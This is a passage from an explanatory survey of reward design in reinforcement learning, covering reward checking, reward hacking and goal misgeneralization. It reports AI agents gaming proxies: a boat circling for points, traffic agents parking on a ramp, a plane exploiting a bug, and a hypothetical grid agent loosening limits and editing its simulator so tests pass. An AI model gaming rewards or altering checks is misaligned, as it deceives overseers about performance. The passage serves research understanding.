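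The usual mistake with the lists was to include a fact that was true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" for a robot that ends by putting it down. No plan can satisfy such a list. This mistake does less harm in a reward function, which can give points for picking the suitcase up and more points for delivering it. When the researchers changed the videos to highlight facts that stopped being true, five new participants got 73% of the lists and 67% of the rewards right. In another variant, which attached rewards to facts alone instead of to combinations of facts and actions, 67% of the lists and 67% of the rewards were right.

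Writing rewards was harder, though. It took people almost twice as long as listing facts, and they rated the mental workload at 12.7 out of 20, compared with 9.4 for the lists. Nearly 87% found the lists easier. Another 15 people had to pick which of three videos matched a given specification, and they were right more than 90% of the time with either form.

This doesn't show that novices write better rewards than Booth and colleagues' experts, because Rani and colleagues used short tasks in which nothing happened by chance and, as they point out, the agent could not get stuck in a loop. An "exit" action ended each task, so an agent could not stay in one place and collect a small reward indefinitely, which was the problem P25 ran into. Rani and colleagues also counted a reward as correct even if it allowed behaviour other than that shown in the video. The two studies are consistent if people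 can assign sensible points to events but have trouble foreseeing what happens when an agent can earn those points repeatedly.

### Checking a reward before training

Knox and colleagues' parked car suggests a general way to check a reward, which is to compare the order in which it ranks some example episodes with the order a person would choose. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn this into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. It is a version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

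σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs of episodes that the person and the reward function rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs with equal returns in which the person ranks one episode higher, and Y is the number with different returns that the person considers equal. A score of 1 means full agreement, and −1 means the two rankings are reversed. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number leaves the score unchanged, and so does potential-based shaping if the episodes in each comparison start in the same way.

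In the paper's example, a successful drive returns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The three outcomes and the gamble form six pairs, and the reward function's ranking matches the person's on five of them. Subtracting the one mismatch from the five matches and dividing by six gives a score of (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67.

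Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, again with Hungry Thirsty. Each participant saw 12 episodes ranked by a supposed expert, and then chose between pairs of reward functions. Without the score, participants picked the reward that trained the better agent 65% of the time, and more than half did no better than chance. With the score, they were right 93% of the time, and 95% when they also had a chart comparing the two rankings. Their workload rating fell from 3.2 to about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7.

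The study's conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking contained no errors because it came from the designer's measure, and the study did not count the time a real expert would have needed to produce it. The participants also only had to choose between finished rewards.

In a later study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight reward weights themselves for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. All participants saw 15 pairs of video clips, along with the expert's preferred clip in each pair and the reward both clips would receive under the current weights. Six participants also saw the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which updated whenever they changed a weight. Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared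 with 20% for the other five. The six also reported a 30% lower workload.

The groups were tiny, and results within them varied widely. The standard error for the group without the coefficient was as large as its average, as would happen if one person's reward nearly always worked and the other four almost never did. The coefficient didn't save much labour either, since people with it adjusted the weights 44 times on average and people without it 50 times. Later in the paper, a computer learns the reward from the expert's preferences.

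A reward function can also get a high score despite a dangerous mistake, because every pair counts equally. Twelve episodes form 66 pairs. If a reward function ranks 65 of them correctly but places a crash above a parked car in the other, it still scores 0.97. Designers should therefore check which pairs are ranked wrongly as well as the score. The chart in the 2025 study makes this easy, and several participants said they liked it for that reason. The choice of episodes also matters, because a set without crashes can't be used to check how a reward function treats them.

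Other proposals try to prevent mistakes earlier. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start by asking why the designer wants each objective on a list. Someone who wants to avoid tolls and use less fuel really wants to save money, so the cost of the trip replaces both. This step should catch many unnecessary hints, such as a penalty for changing lanes. The designer then finds something measurable for each objective and sets the weights by answering questions about pairs of hypothetical trips. Each answer rules out some possible weights, and a well-chosen question rules out a large share of those that remain, so the number of questions stays manageable.

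The method assumes that the person answers consistently and that a weighted sum can express what they want. It also can't guarantee good measurements. One of the paper's examples uses peak acceleration to stand for collisions, but a car that brakes hard to avoid a child also has high peak acceleration.

Questions about hypothetical trips can cover crashes without anyone having to drive. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) base their method on such questions and use language models for part of the design work. They tested it on pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and highway driving, and scored the results with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. The method's rewards matched the intended preferences better than rewards that a language model wrote directly from a description of the task. The preferences in these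 tests came from a known reward function or from a language model, so the tests don't show how well the method works with answers from real patients or drivers.

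## What strong optimisation does to an incomplete reward

A designer can check a reward against people's preferences only on episodes that somebody has thought of, and training may find others. A well-known example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course but not for progress around it. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on the game's score, which the researchers assumed would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep knocking over the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

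Researchers call this reward hacking. The agent scores well on the proxy reward, the designer's imperfect stand-in for the intended task, but fails at the task itself. According to DeepMind (2020), the targets were a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based, as happened with the bicycle.

### Trading away what the reward leaves out

The boat's reward had no term for finishing. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains why such omissions matter with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box and a vase is in its way, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and nobody can list every kind of damage. A reward that covers one aspect of the world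 gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in its task.

Amodei and colleagues call the broken vase a negative side effect. They use "reward hacking" for solutions that satisfy the reward as written but defeat its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess might close its eyes. A robot rewarded for using bleach, because bleach use normally goes up with the amount of cleaning done, might learn to pour it down the drain. The bleach example is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target.

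An agent won't necessarily harm something its reward omits, but harm becomes likely when that thing competes for limited resources with something the reward includes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about four attributes, but the reward covers only some of them.

A simplified version has only two attributes, advertising revenue and the community's well-being, and the designer values their sum. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the two numbers can add up to at most 100. The reward counts only revenue, and the system starts with low revenue and high well-being.

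| Revenue (the proxy) | Highest possible well-being | Total value to the designer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 13.7 |
| 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 9 | 4.4 | 13.4 |
| 9.9 | 1.4 | 11.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the proxy works well, and a designer who checked only the early results would see revenue and total value rise together. After the halfway point of the trade, each gain in revenue lowers well-being by more than the gain is worth. The last 0.1 of revenue lowers well-being by 1.4, and the designer ends up worse off than at the start.

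The loss is limited here because well-being can't fall below 0. Suppose instead that it has no floor, and that the first extra point of revenue reduces well-being by 1 point, with each further point reducing it by twice as much as the one before. Ten points of revenue then lower well-being by 1,023 points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves out an attribute eventually pushes the total below any given level. The conditions are that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable, and that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof also assumes that the agent never stops optimising. A robot that switches itself off once the room is tidy would stop before the losses became large.

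Adding a term to a reward function can be as harmful as leaving one out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a proxy that gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for an intermediate stage. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but the agent can reach it only once every 1,000 steps, for an average of 0.1 points per step. If staying at the intermediate stage earns 5 points per step, the agent earns far more by staying there than by pursuing the goal.

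### More capable agents, worse results

In the revenue example, a system that stopped early would have served its designer better than one that optimised fully. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for this pattern in trained agents. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19 and insulin treatment for diabetes. For each one, they defined a "true" reward, trained agents on a flawed proxy and scored them on the true reward.

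The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave the right quantities the wrong weights. Others used the wrong quantity to represent a concept, such as average speed to represent a lack of congestion. One measured the right thing in too small an area. The table shows how the true reward changed as the researchers made the agents' neural networks larger.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
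|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 | Weight on health too small | No |
| COVID-19 | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No |
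| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

The sudden drops, which Pan and colleagues call phase transitions, came with a change in the agents' behaviour. In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled cars that had to merge onto a highway, and its reward was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the highway traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged. Suppose 20 cars on the highway slow from 25 to 23 metres per second to let in one car travelling at 20. The average speed of the 21 cars is then about 22.9. If the merging car stays parked, the average is about 23.8, so the reward is higher even though that car never reaches its destination.

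Longer training and finer control over actions also lowered the true reward in some cases. In Riverraid, when the proxy put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did no harm, but longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. In a traffic simulation, letting the agent control acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

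Some of these results depend on what counts as the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks gave more insulin and reduced the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because they take the true reward to be the patient's expected costs, with insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. A patient with good insurance might consider the proxy the right goal. The traffic example is more convincing, since hardly anyone would want a car to stay on the ramp forever. Pan and colleagues also designed the flaws themselves, so five failures out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail.

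Greater capability does not always reduce the true reward. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks flew more skilfully, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints. Some agents, however, exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could not crash and did not need to shoot.

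Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward can help a designer spot a bad proxy, but it can also miss one. In the simulations, pairs with very high correlations showed no hacking and those with negative correlations showed the most. Most pairs were positively correlated, however, and hacking still occurred in some of them. A correlation describes only the behaviour it was measured on, and a more capable agent may behave differently.

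Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a smaller network that people had judged acceptable. They scored each detector by how often it rated a randomly chosen bad policy more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 50%. The highest score on any task was 88.9%, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one task.

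### When two rewards can disagree

These experiments tested particular proxies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies are safe however training proceeds. Write J₁(π) for the average return of policy π under one reward function and J₂(π) for its average return under another. The two reward functions are hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that

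J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward function are hackable if switching from one policy to another can improve the proxy reward while making the true reward worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the reward functions are unhackable. Whether they are hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are available.

Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided the robot makes a definite choice about each room. It gives nothing for the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

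This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic. On average, this is worth 1.5 to the owner but earns only 0.5 from the proxy. Cleaning only the attic is worth 1 to the owner and earns 1 from the proxy. The proxy is therefore hackable, because it ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this nearly always happens. Their theorem applies to Markov rewards in environments with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. The paper's abstract mentions only the first case, saying that one of them must be constant, but the full theorem also allows harmless changes, such as doubling every reward or adding potential-based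 shaping.

The reason is geometric. Each policy can be placed on a map according to its discounted visit counts, which Abel and colleagues' algorithm also uses. A reward function is then like a flat, tilted surface above the map, and its height at each point is that policy's return. If the proxy rises towards the north and the true reward towards the north-east, a step of two metres west and one metre north raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. Such a step always exists unless one surface is level or both rise in exactly the same direction.

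The argument needs only a little room to move in every direction on the map, so limiting the agent to policies with close to the best possible proxy return, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help. But for a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic policies, there is always some useful proxy that is unhackable and still ranks them differently from the true reward.

This doesn't make every other proxy useless, because the definition counts any reversal, however small. If a designer wants a collision to cancel out the reward for 20 parcels and writes 21 by mistake, the reward is hackable, but the robot will only be slightly too careful. The definition also counts reversals that training is unlikely to reach. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes that could, in principle, solve climate change instead. That policy would have a low proxy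 reward and a high true one, which makes the pair hackable, but no dishwashing agent would come across it. They call their definition arguably too strict and say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a less strict definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that is correlated with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. If human play is the reference and the true reward is for finishing the race, the circling boat's proxy would be hackable. The proxy with the mistyped penalty would not be, as long as the robot trained on it still did better than the policy it replaced.

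### How long the message would have to be

Neither definition covers how bad the results can get. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) approaches this by treating the reward as a message from the designer to the agent and working out how long that message must be to keep a very capable agent safe.

In this model, an outcome is a full record of what happens. If the agent maintains a company's software, the outcome would include every request, all the incoming data and the logs from every test. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer can't write this function down exactly, so they send a message about it instead, which might be code, a set of human judgements or both. The proxy reward comes from that message. The agent learns how its environment works only after the proxy reward is set, and then it picks the policy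 with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues measure the message in bits. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so ten bits can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. The message must be at least as long as the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits of information that the proxy provides about the true reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which will fall over and lie there. This is useless but does little harm. They call the best value that such an uninformed policy can achieve the "contemporary value". The second is a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward, such as the output of an untrained network, and might rearrange the world into something that nobody wants. They call the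 best average result of this kind the "primordial value" and assume that it is much lower than the contemporary value. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between these two values.

Their main theorem says that if the agent's average performance is at or above the threshold, then

bits in the message ≥ (1/p) × D.

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The outcome used is the one for which this average is highest. D measures how much information it takes to pick out acceptable outcomes. Formally, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between two biased coins. One lands heads with a probability equal to the threshold, and the other with a probability slightly above the primordial value.

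Marklund and colleagues prove a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe and one in a million is attainable, and the designer doesn't know which. Imagine sorting all outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The agent will choose the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. To be sure of a safe result, the designer needs a safe outcome at the top of every group. Picking out one safe outcome among 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the whole message needs about 10 million. If the designer is content with a safe result half the time, D is

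0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.999) ≈ 4,

and the message needs about 4 million bits.

That is half a megabyte, less than many photographs, so the message is impractically long only if the real numbers are much larger. For the software agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures the information needed to find any acceptable outcome, not to describe a particular one. For D to reach a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, acceptable outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of 8 trillion. Acceptable outcomes might be this rare among long records, just as readable English is among long random strings of letters. But readable strings follow common patterns, which a much shorter message can describe, and the main theorem assumes no such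 patterns exist.

### Testing the assumptions

Under that assumption, the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about any other. Handcrafted rewards work the opposite way, because a single line of code can penalise every possible blackout.

Marklund and colleagues recognise this limitation and prove a second theorem for outcomes that fall into known groups, where all outcomes in a group have the same value. The formula is the same, but p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that p could still be tiny, for example if the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. They call this an extreme form of the natural idea that similar outcomes are about equally attainable, but such an extreme seems unlikely for broad groups. "The lights stayed on all day" covers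 so many outcomes that a capable agent could bring about one of them in most environments. If p for that group were one half, the bound in the simple example would drop from 4 million bits to 8. An 8-bit reward wouldn't necessarily be safe, but the theorem would no longer rule it out.

The theorems also assume that what is good is unrelated to what is attainable. In practice, designers mostly ask for things they believe are possible, so they can focus their message on those. This helps less with an agent that can do things its designer never imagined, which is the kind of agent the model describes.

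Another assumption is that the agent knows its environment and finds the best policy for the proxy. No trained agent does this perfectly. Developers also usually stop training and then use the system without further changes, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such a system is safe. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that problems can begin with imperfect agents, since their traffic agents were small networks in a simple simulation.

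The theorems also assume that the reward depends only on outcomes, which is what "consequentialist" means in the paper's title. They don't cover training an agent to imitate human actions, or rewards that penalise certain actions whatever their results. Both approaches give up part of the appeal of rewarding outcomes, which is that a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

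Finally, the designer has to settle on the reward before the agent learns about its environment, which few designers do. The team behind Gran Turismo Sophy, for example, rewrote the agent's collision penalties several times after watching it drive.

### Holding back and making repairs

Marklund and colleagues also show that a poor reward can be useful if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. They start with a set of policies that look equally good to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes, and choose among them at random. They then shift the probabilities towards policies with a higher proxy reward by multiplying each policy's probability by e^(λf) and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponent contains f, the policy's expected proxy reward, and λ, which sets how hard the agent optimises.

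For example, suppose there are 1,000 policies. Of these, 499 are mediocre, with a true value of 0.4 and a proxy reward of 0, and 500 are better, with a true value of 0.6 and a proxy reward of 1. The last one exploits a loophole and has a true value of −1 and a proxy reward of 3.

| λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.44 |
| 5 | −0.96 |

Mild optimisation mostly moves the agent from mediocre policies to better ones. Strong optimisation makes it choose the loophole almost every time.

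The paper calls this Goldilocks' law and describes it as showing that the right limit on capability yields valuable outcomes. The theorem proves only that, for a message of any length, some proxy and some value of λ do better than the contemporary value, as long as some of the starting policies are really better than others. The improvement could be tiny, and the theorem doesn't help the designer find the right λ, which is hard to do without measuring the true reward.

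Designers can also repair the reward. Most recorded cases of reward hacking were harmless, and Marklund and colleagues agree that designers could typically fix them by changing the objective. OpenAI called the boat's behaviour "harmless and amusing", and a reward for finishing the race would have removed the reason to stay in the lagoon. Amodei and colleagues accept that developers can correct such problems in relatively simple systems as they go along, without much harm.

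Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a theoretical reason why repairs can work. In the revenue example, rewarding revenue helps as long as revenue is lower than well-being. A designer who checks regularly can stop the system when the two are equal and their total is 14.1, before the total falls to 10. They prove that repeated updates like this keep improving the result if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react and doesn't interfere with the updates. Another option is to stop the agent from changing anything the reward leaves out, but this is hard because there are many such things and nobody has listed them.

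Repairs also depend on the designer noticing the problem in time. Marklund and colleagues imagine a software agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for having few outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer could forbid both changes once someone spotted them. That would be harder than spotting the problem with OpenAI's boat, which researchers could watch going in circles, because the grid's operators would see fewer outages and passing tests until the blackout happened.

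## Why the same reward can teach different goals

OpenAI's racing boat learned what its reward function favoured, but that function was flawed. An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward function. The agent receives only the numbers that the function produces, and pursuing different goals can earn the same numbers.

### How a reward changes a policy

Many agents learn by policy gradient, a method that adjusts the policy directly instead of working it out from value estimates. The policy is usually a neural network with many adjustable numbers, written θ (theta), and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. After an episode with return G, the simplest version of the method changes θ by

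Δθ = α × G × [∇log π(a₁|s₁) + ∇log π(a₂|s₂) + …].

Moving θ in the direction of a ∇log π term makes one of the agent's actions more likely in the state where the agent took it. The learning rate α and the return G are only multipliers. A large positive return makes those actions much more likely, a return of 0 changes nothing, and a negative return makes them less likely.

Suppose the policy in the four-cell corridor has one number θ for each cell and steps right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, this probability is 50% and the ∇log π term for a step to the right is 0.5. An agent that happens to walk straight out has a return of 0.81, so with α = 1, θ rises by 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.41, in each of the three cells it stepped from. The chance of stepping right in those cells goes from 50% to 60%. If the exit were worth 2 instead of 1, the chance would go to 69%. The update is calculated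 from the states the agent was in, the actions it took and the return, without any description of the goal of getting out.

Many algorithms also train a value function, called the critic, and multiply the policy's update by the difference between the return and the critic's estimate. The critic can be just as ambiguous. Suppose every level of a game ends with a coin next to a wall, and reaching them earns a reward of 10. The critic adds up two inputs, each multiplied by a weight. The input for the coin is 1 and the input for the wall is 3, because the wall takes up more of the picture. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, so if both weights start at 0, they settle at 1 for the coin and 3 for the wall, since 1 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 10. This critic is perfectly accurate in training, but it would value a wall without a coin at 9 and a coin without a wall at 1.

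Now suppose one designer rewards an agent for reaching the coin and another rewards it for reaching the right-hand end of the level. If the coin is always at the right-hand end in training, the two functions give the same reward in every episode and so produce the same updates. Starting from the same random numbers, the two designers would get identical agents. If the coin is then placed somewhere else, that agent can't do what both designers want.

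### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a route, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

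In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that merely coincided with the intended one in training. In one example, the coin an agent was meant to collect was always at the end of the training levels, and the agent learned to go to the end instead. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the reward function was correct, because the agent received a reward if and only if it collected the coin. Rewriting the function wouldn't have helped. Any function that rewards the coin gives the same rewards in those levels as one that rewards reaching the end, so the designer has to change the levels or the learner.

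"Run to the end" is one interpretation of the agent's behaviour, and "go to the wall" is another. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. But the critic gave its highest value to the position just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on its estimates. The same training run and reward had therefore produced different wrong goals in the policy and the critic.

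The agent wasn't completely indifferent to the coin, since it missed the coin slightly less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, suggests that a small advantage like this may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

In two other games, the researchers tested agents in mazes that differed from the training mazes. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept going there when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so it did well to collect every key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

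Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, count a failure in a new situation as goal misgeneralization only if the system could do the intended task there, perhaps after a little extra training, but its behaviour fits some other goal. An agent that simply breaks down doesn't qualify. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why the distinction matters, using the example of an agent that plans with a model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving a poor model of the world helps, but if the model of reward is wrong, a better model of the world makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

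### Other goals that fit the training

Shah and colleagues collected cases in which the intended and learned goals differed in less obvious ways. In one grid world, an agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which give no reward but destroy a monster on contact. In 25-step episodes, monsters are nearly always present, so collecting shields is sensible. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept prioritizing shields over apples. The unfamiliar situation arose because the agent had destroyed the monsters, not because anyone had changed the environment.

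Another agent learned continuously, without separate episodes, and got reward for chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are left. While it was clumsy, any improvement in chopping increased its reward, so "chop as fast as possible" and "chop sustainably" led to the same changes. Once it became skilled, it wiped out the trees in most copies of its world, then got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing.

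Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another team had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training a second player often showed it that order. When they replaced this player with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed the new player and did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the negative rewards it was getting.

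The same ambiguity can arise without reinforcement learning. The researchers showed the language model Gopher ten worked examples in which the model asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. All ten examples were consistent with a rule of always asking at least one question. When Gopher was then asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was.

Outside the laboratory, it can be hard to tell whether a failure came from the reward or the learning. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen so few harmful requests in training that the goal "give an informative answer" fitted its rewards. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues don't say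 which explanation is right. They also note that they designed many of their examples to go wrong, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

### Which goal the agent learns

Brown and Young (2026) tried to predict which goal an agent would learn in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red cross, with a reward of 1 for reaching it and a penalty of 0.1 for each step that didn't. Some agents then had a second round of training with a different object. Finally, the researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering 276 pairs, and recorded which one it reached first.

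The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never involved such choices. For each agent, Brown and Young scored the objects based on some of the agent's choices, then used the scores to predict which object it would pick more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Shape influenced the agents more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. The two experiments used different objects and networks, so designers can't draw a general rule from either about which feature an agent will learn to pursue.

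Brown and Young also found that goals from the first round of training persisted through the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new features. This can happen to the critic with two inputs. If earlier training taught it to value the wall at 10, its estimate is already correct when a coin appears next to the wall, so there is no error to correct and the coin's weight stays at 0.

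Their predictive model works in a similar way. It represents each agent by ten numbers, one for each colour or shape, and simulates how training changes them, with some features learned faster than others. With 57 settings shared across all 298 agents in the larger data set, it predicted the agents' choices better than the alternatives tested. A version fitted only to agents with one round of training also worked for agents with two. But a version that left out the order of training did nearly as well, so the order seems to account for only a small part of the differences. The study covers one kind of network in one kind of maze, with one training run per agent.

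### Does the agent want the reward?

Alex Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that the textbook description of a reinforcement learning agent as trying to maximise reward confuses what the training process does with what the trained agent wants. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. Turner expects that training won't usually produce one.

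Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each reward updates the robot to make it more likely to act the same way in that situation, which strengthens whatever went into spotting the rubbish and picking it up. If the robot has never acted on a thought about the button, no update has strengthened such thoughts. By the time it is intelligent enough to understand the button, it may already care about tidying up. It could then foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of tidying up, and decide not to press it.

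Turner also sees reward as a tool for shaping the agent's thinking rather than a statement of how good something is, so the designer should ask what a reward will strengthen, not whether it would be safe to maximise. Reward shaping fits this view well, since a designer who adds a reward for approaching the exit doesn't value the approach for its own sake. In a talk on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes a similar tension between requiring reward to provide simple signals for learning and requiring it to be what the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

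Training selects agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as agents that seek reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly want other things. Selection also depends on the route that training takes. *Models don't get reward* raises the caveat that if two policies earn the same reward but small mistakes are disastrous for one of them, training is less likely to arrive at that one.

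This reply is weaker when the reward differs from the task. If the person with the button sometimes rewards hiding rubbish under a rug, a robot that aims for reward will earn more than one that aims for a clean room, so further training should favour aiming for reward. Training on many different tasks could have a similar effect, because reward may be the only thing the tasks have in common. Turner accepts that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward, but answers that it strengthens the tendency to do the rewarded activities just as much.

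Some theorems guarantee that an agent ends up with the best policy for its reward. Turner argues that they don't apply to agents in the real world because they require the agent to try everything, and an agent that did so would soon destroy itself. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy gradient methods that don't use a model of the world. Critics point out that even with these methods, the network could learn by itself to plan ahead for reward.

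The update formula supports Turner's claim that agents don't automatically want reward, but it doesn't rule out that some do. CoinRun can't settle the question because its agent wasn't shown its reward separately. The agent that followed the misleading player could see its rewards and ignored them, which fits Turner's view but is only one case. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, later clarified that reward-seeking is compatible with the essay's main point and, in Järviniemi's view, very likely in some forms. Järviniemi still holds that claims of reward-seeking need evidence and don't follow from the definition of reinforcement learning.

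### Not lying and not getting caught

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees that an agent's goals can differ from its reward. Byrnes's essay *Reward Function Design* (2025) gives the example of the many people who avoid addictive drugs because they don't want to become addicted. Such a drug would produce a large reward in the brain, but people choose between plans using what they have learned to value, and they expect the drug to be bad for them. Byrnes worries that with more training, learned values fit the reward more closely, including its mistakes.

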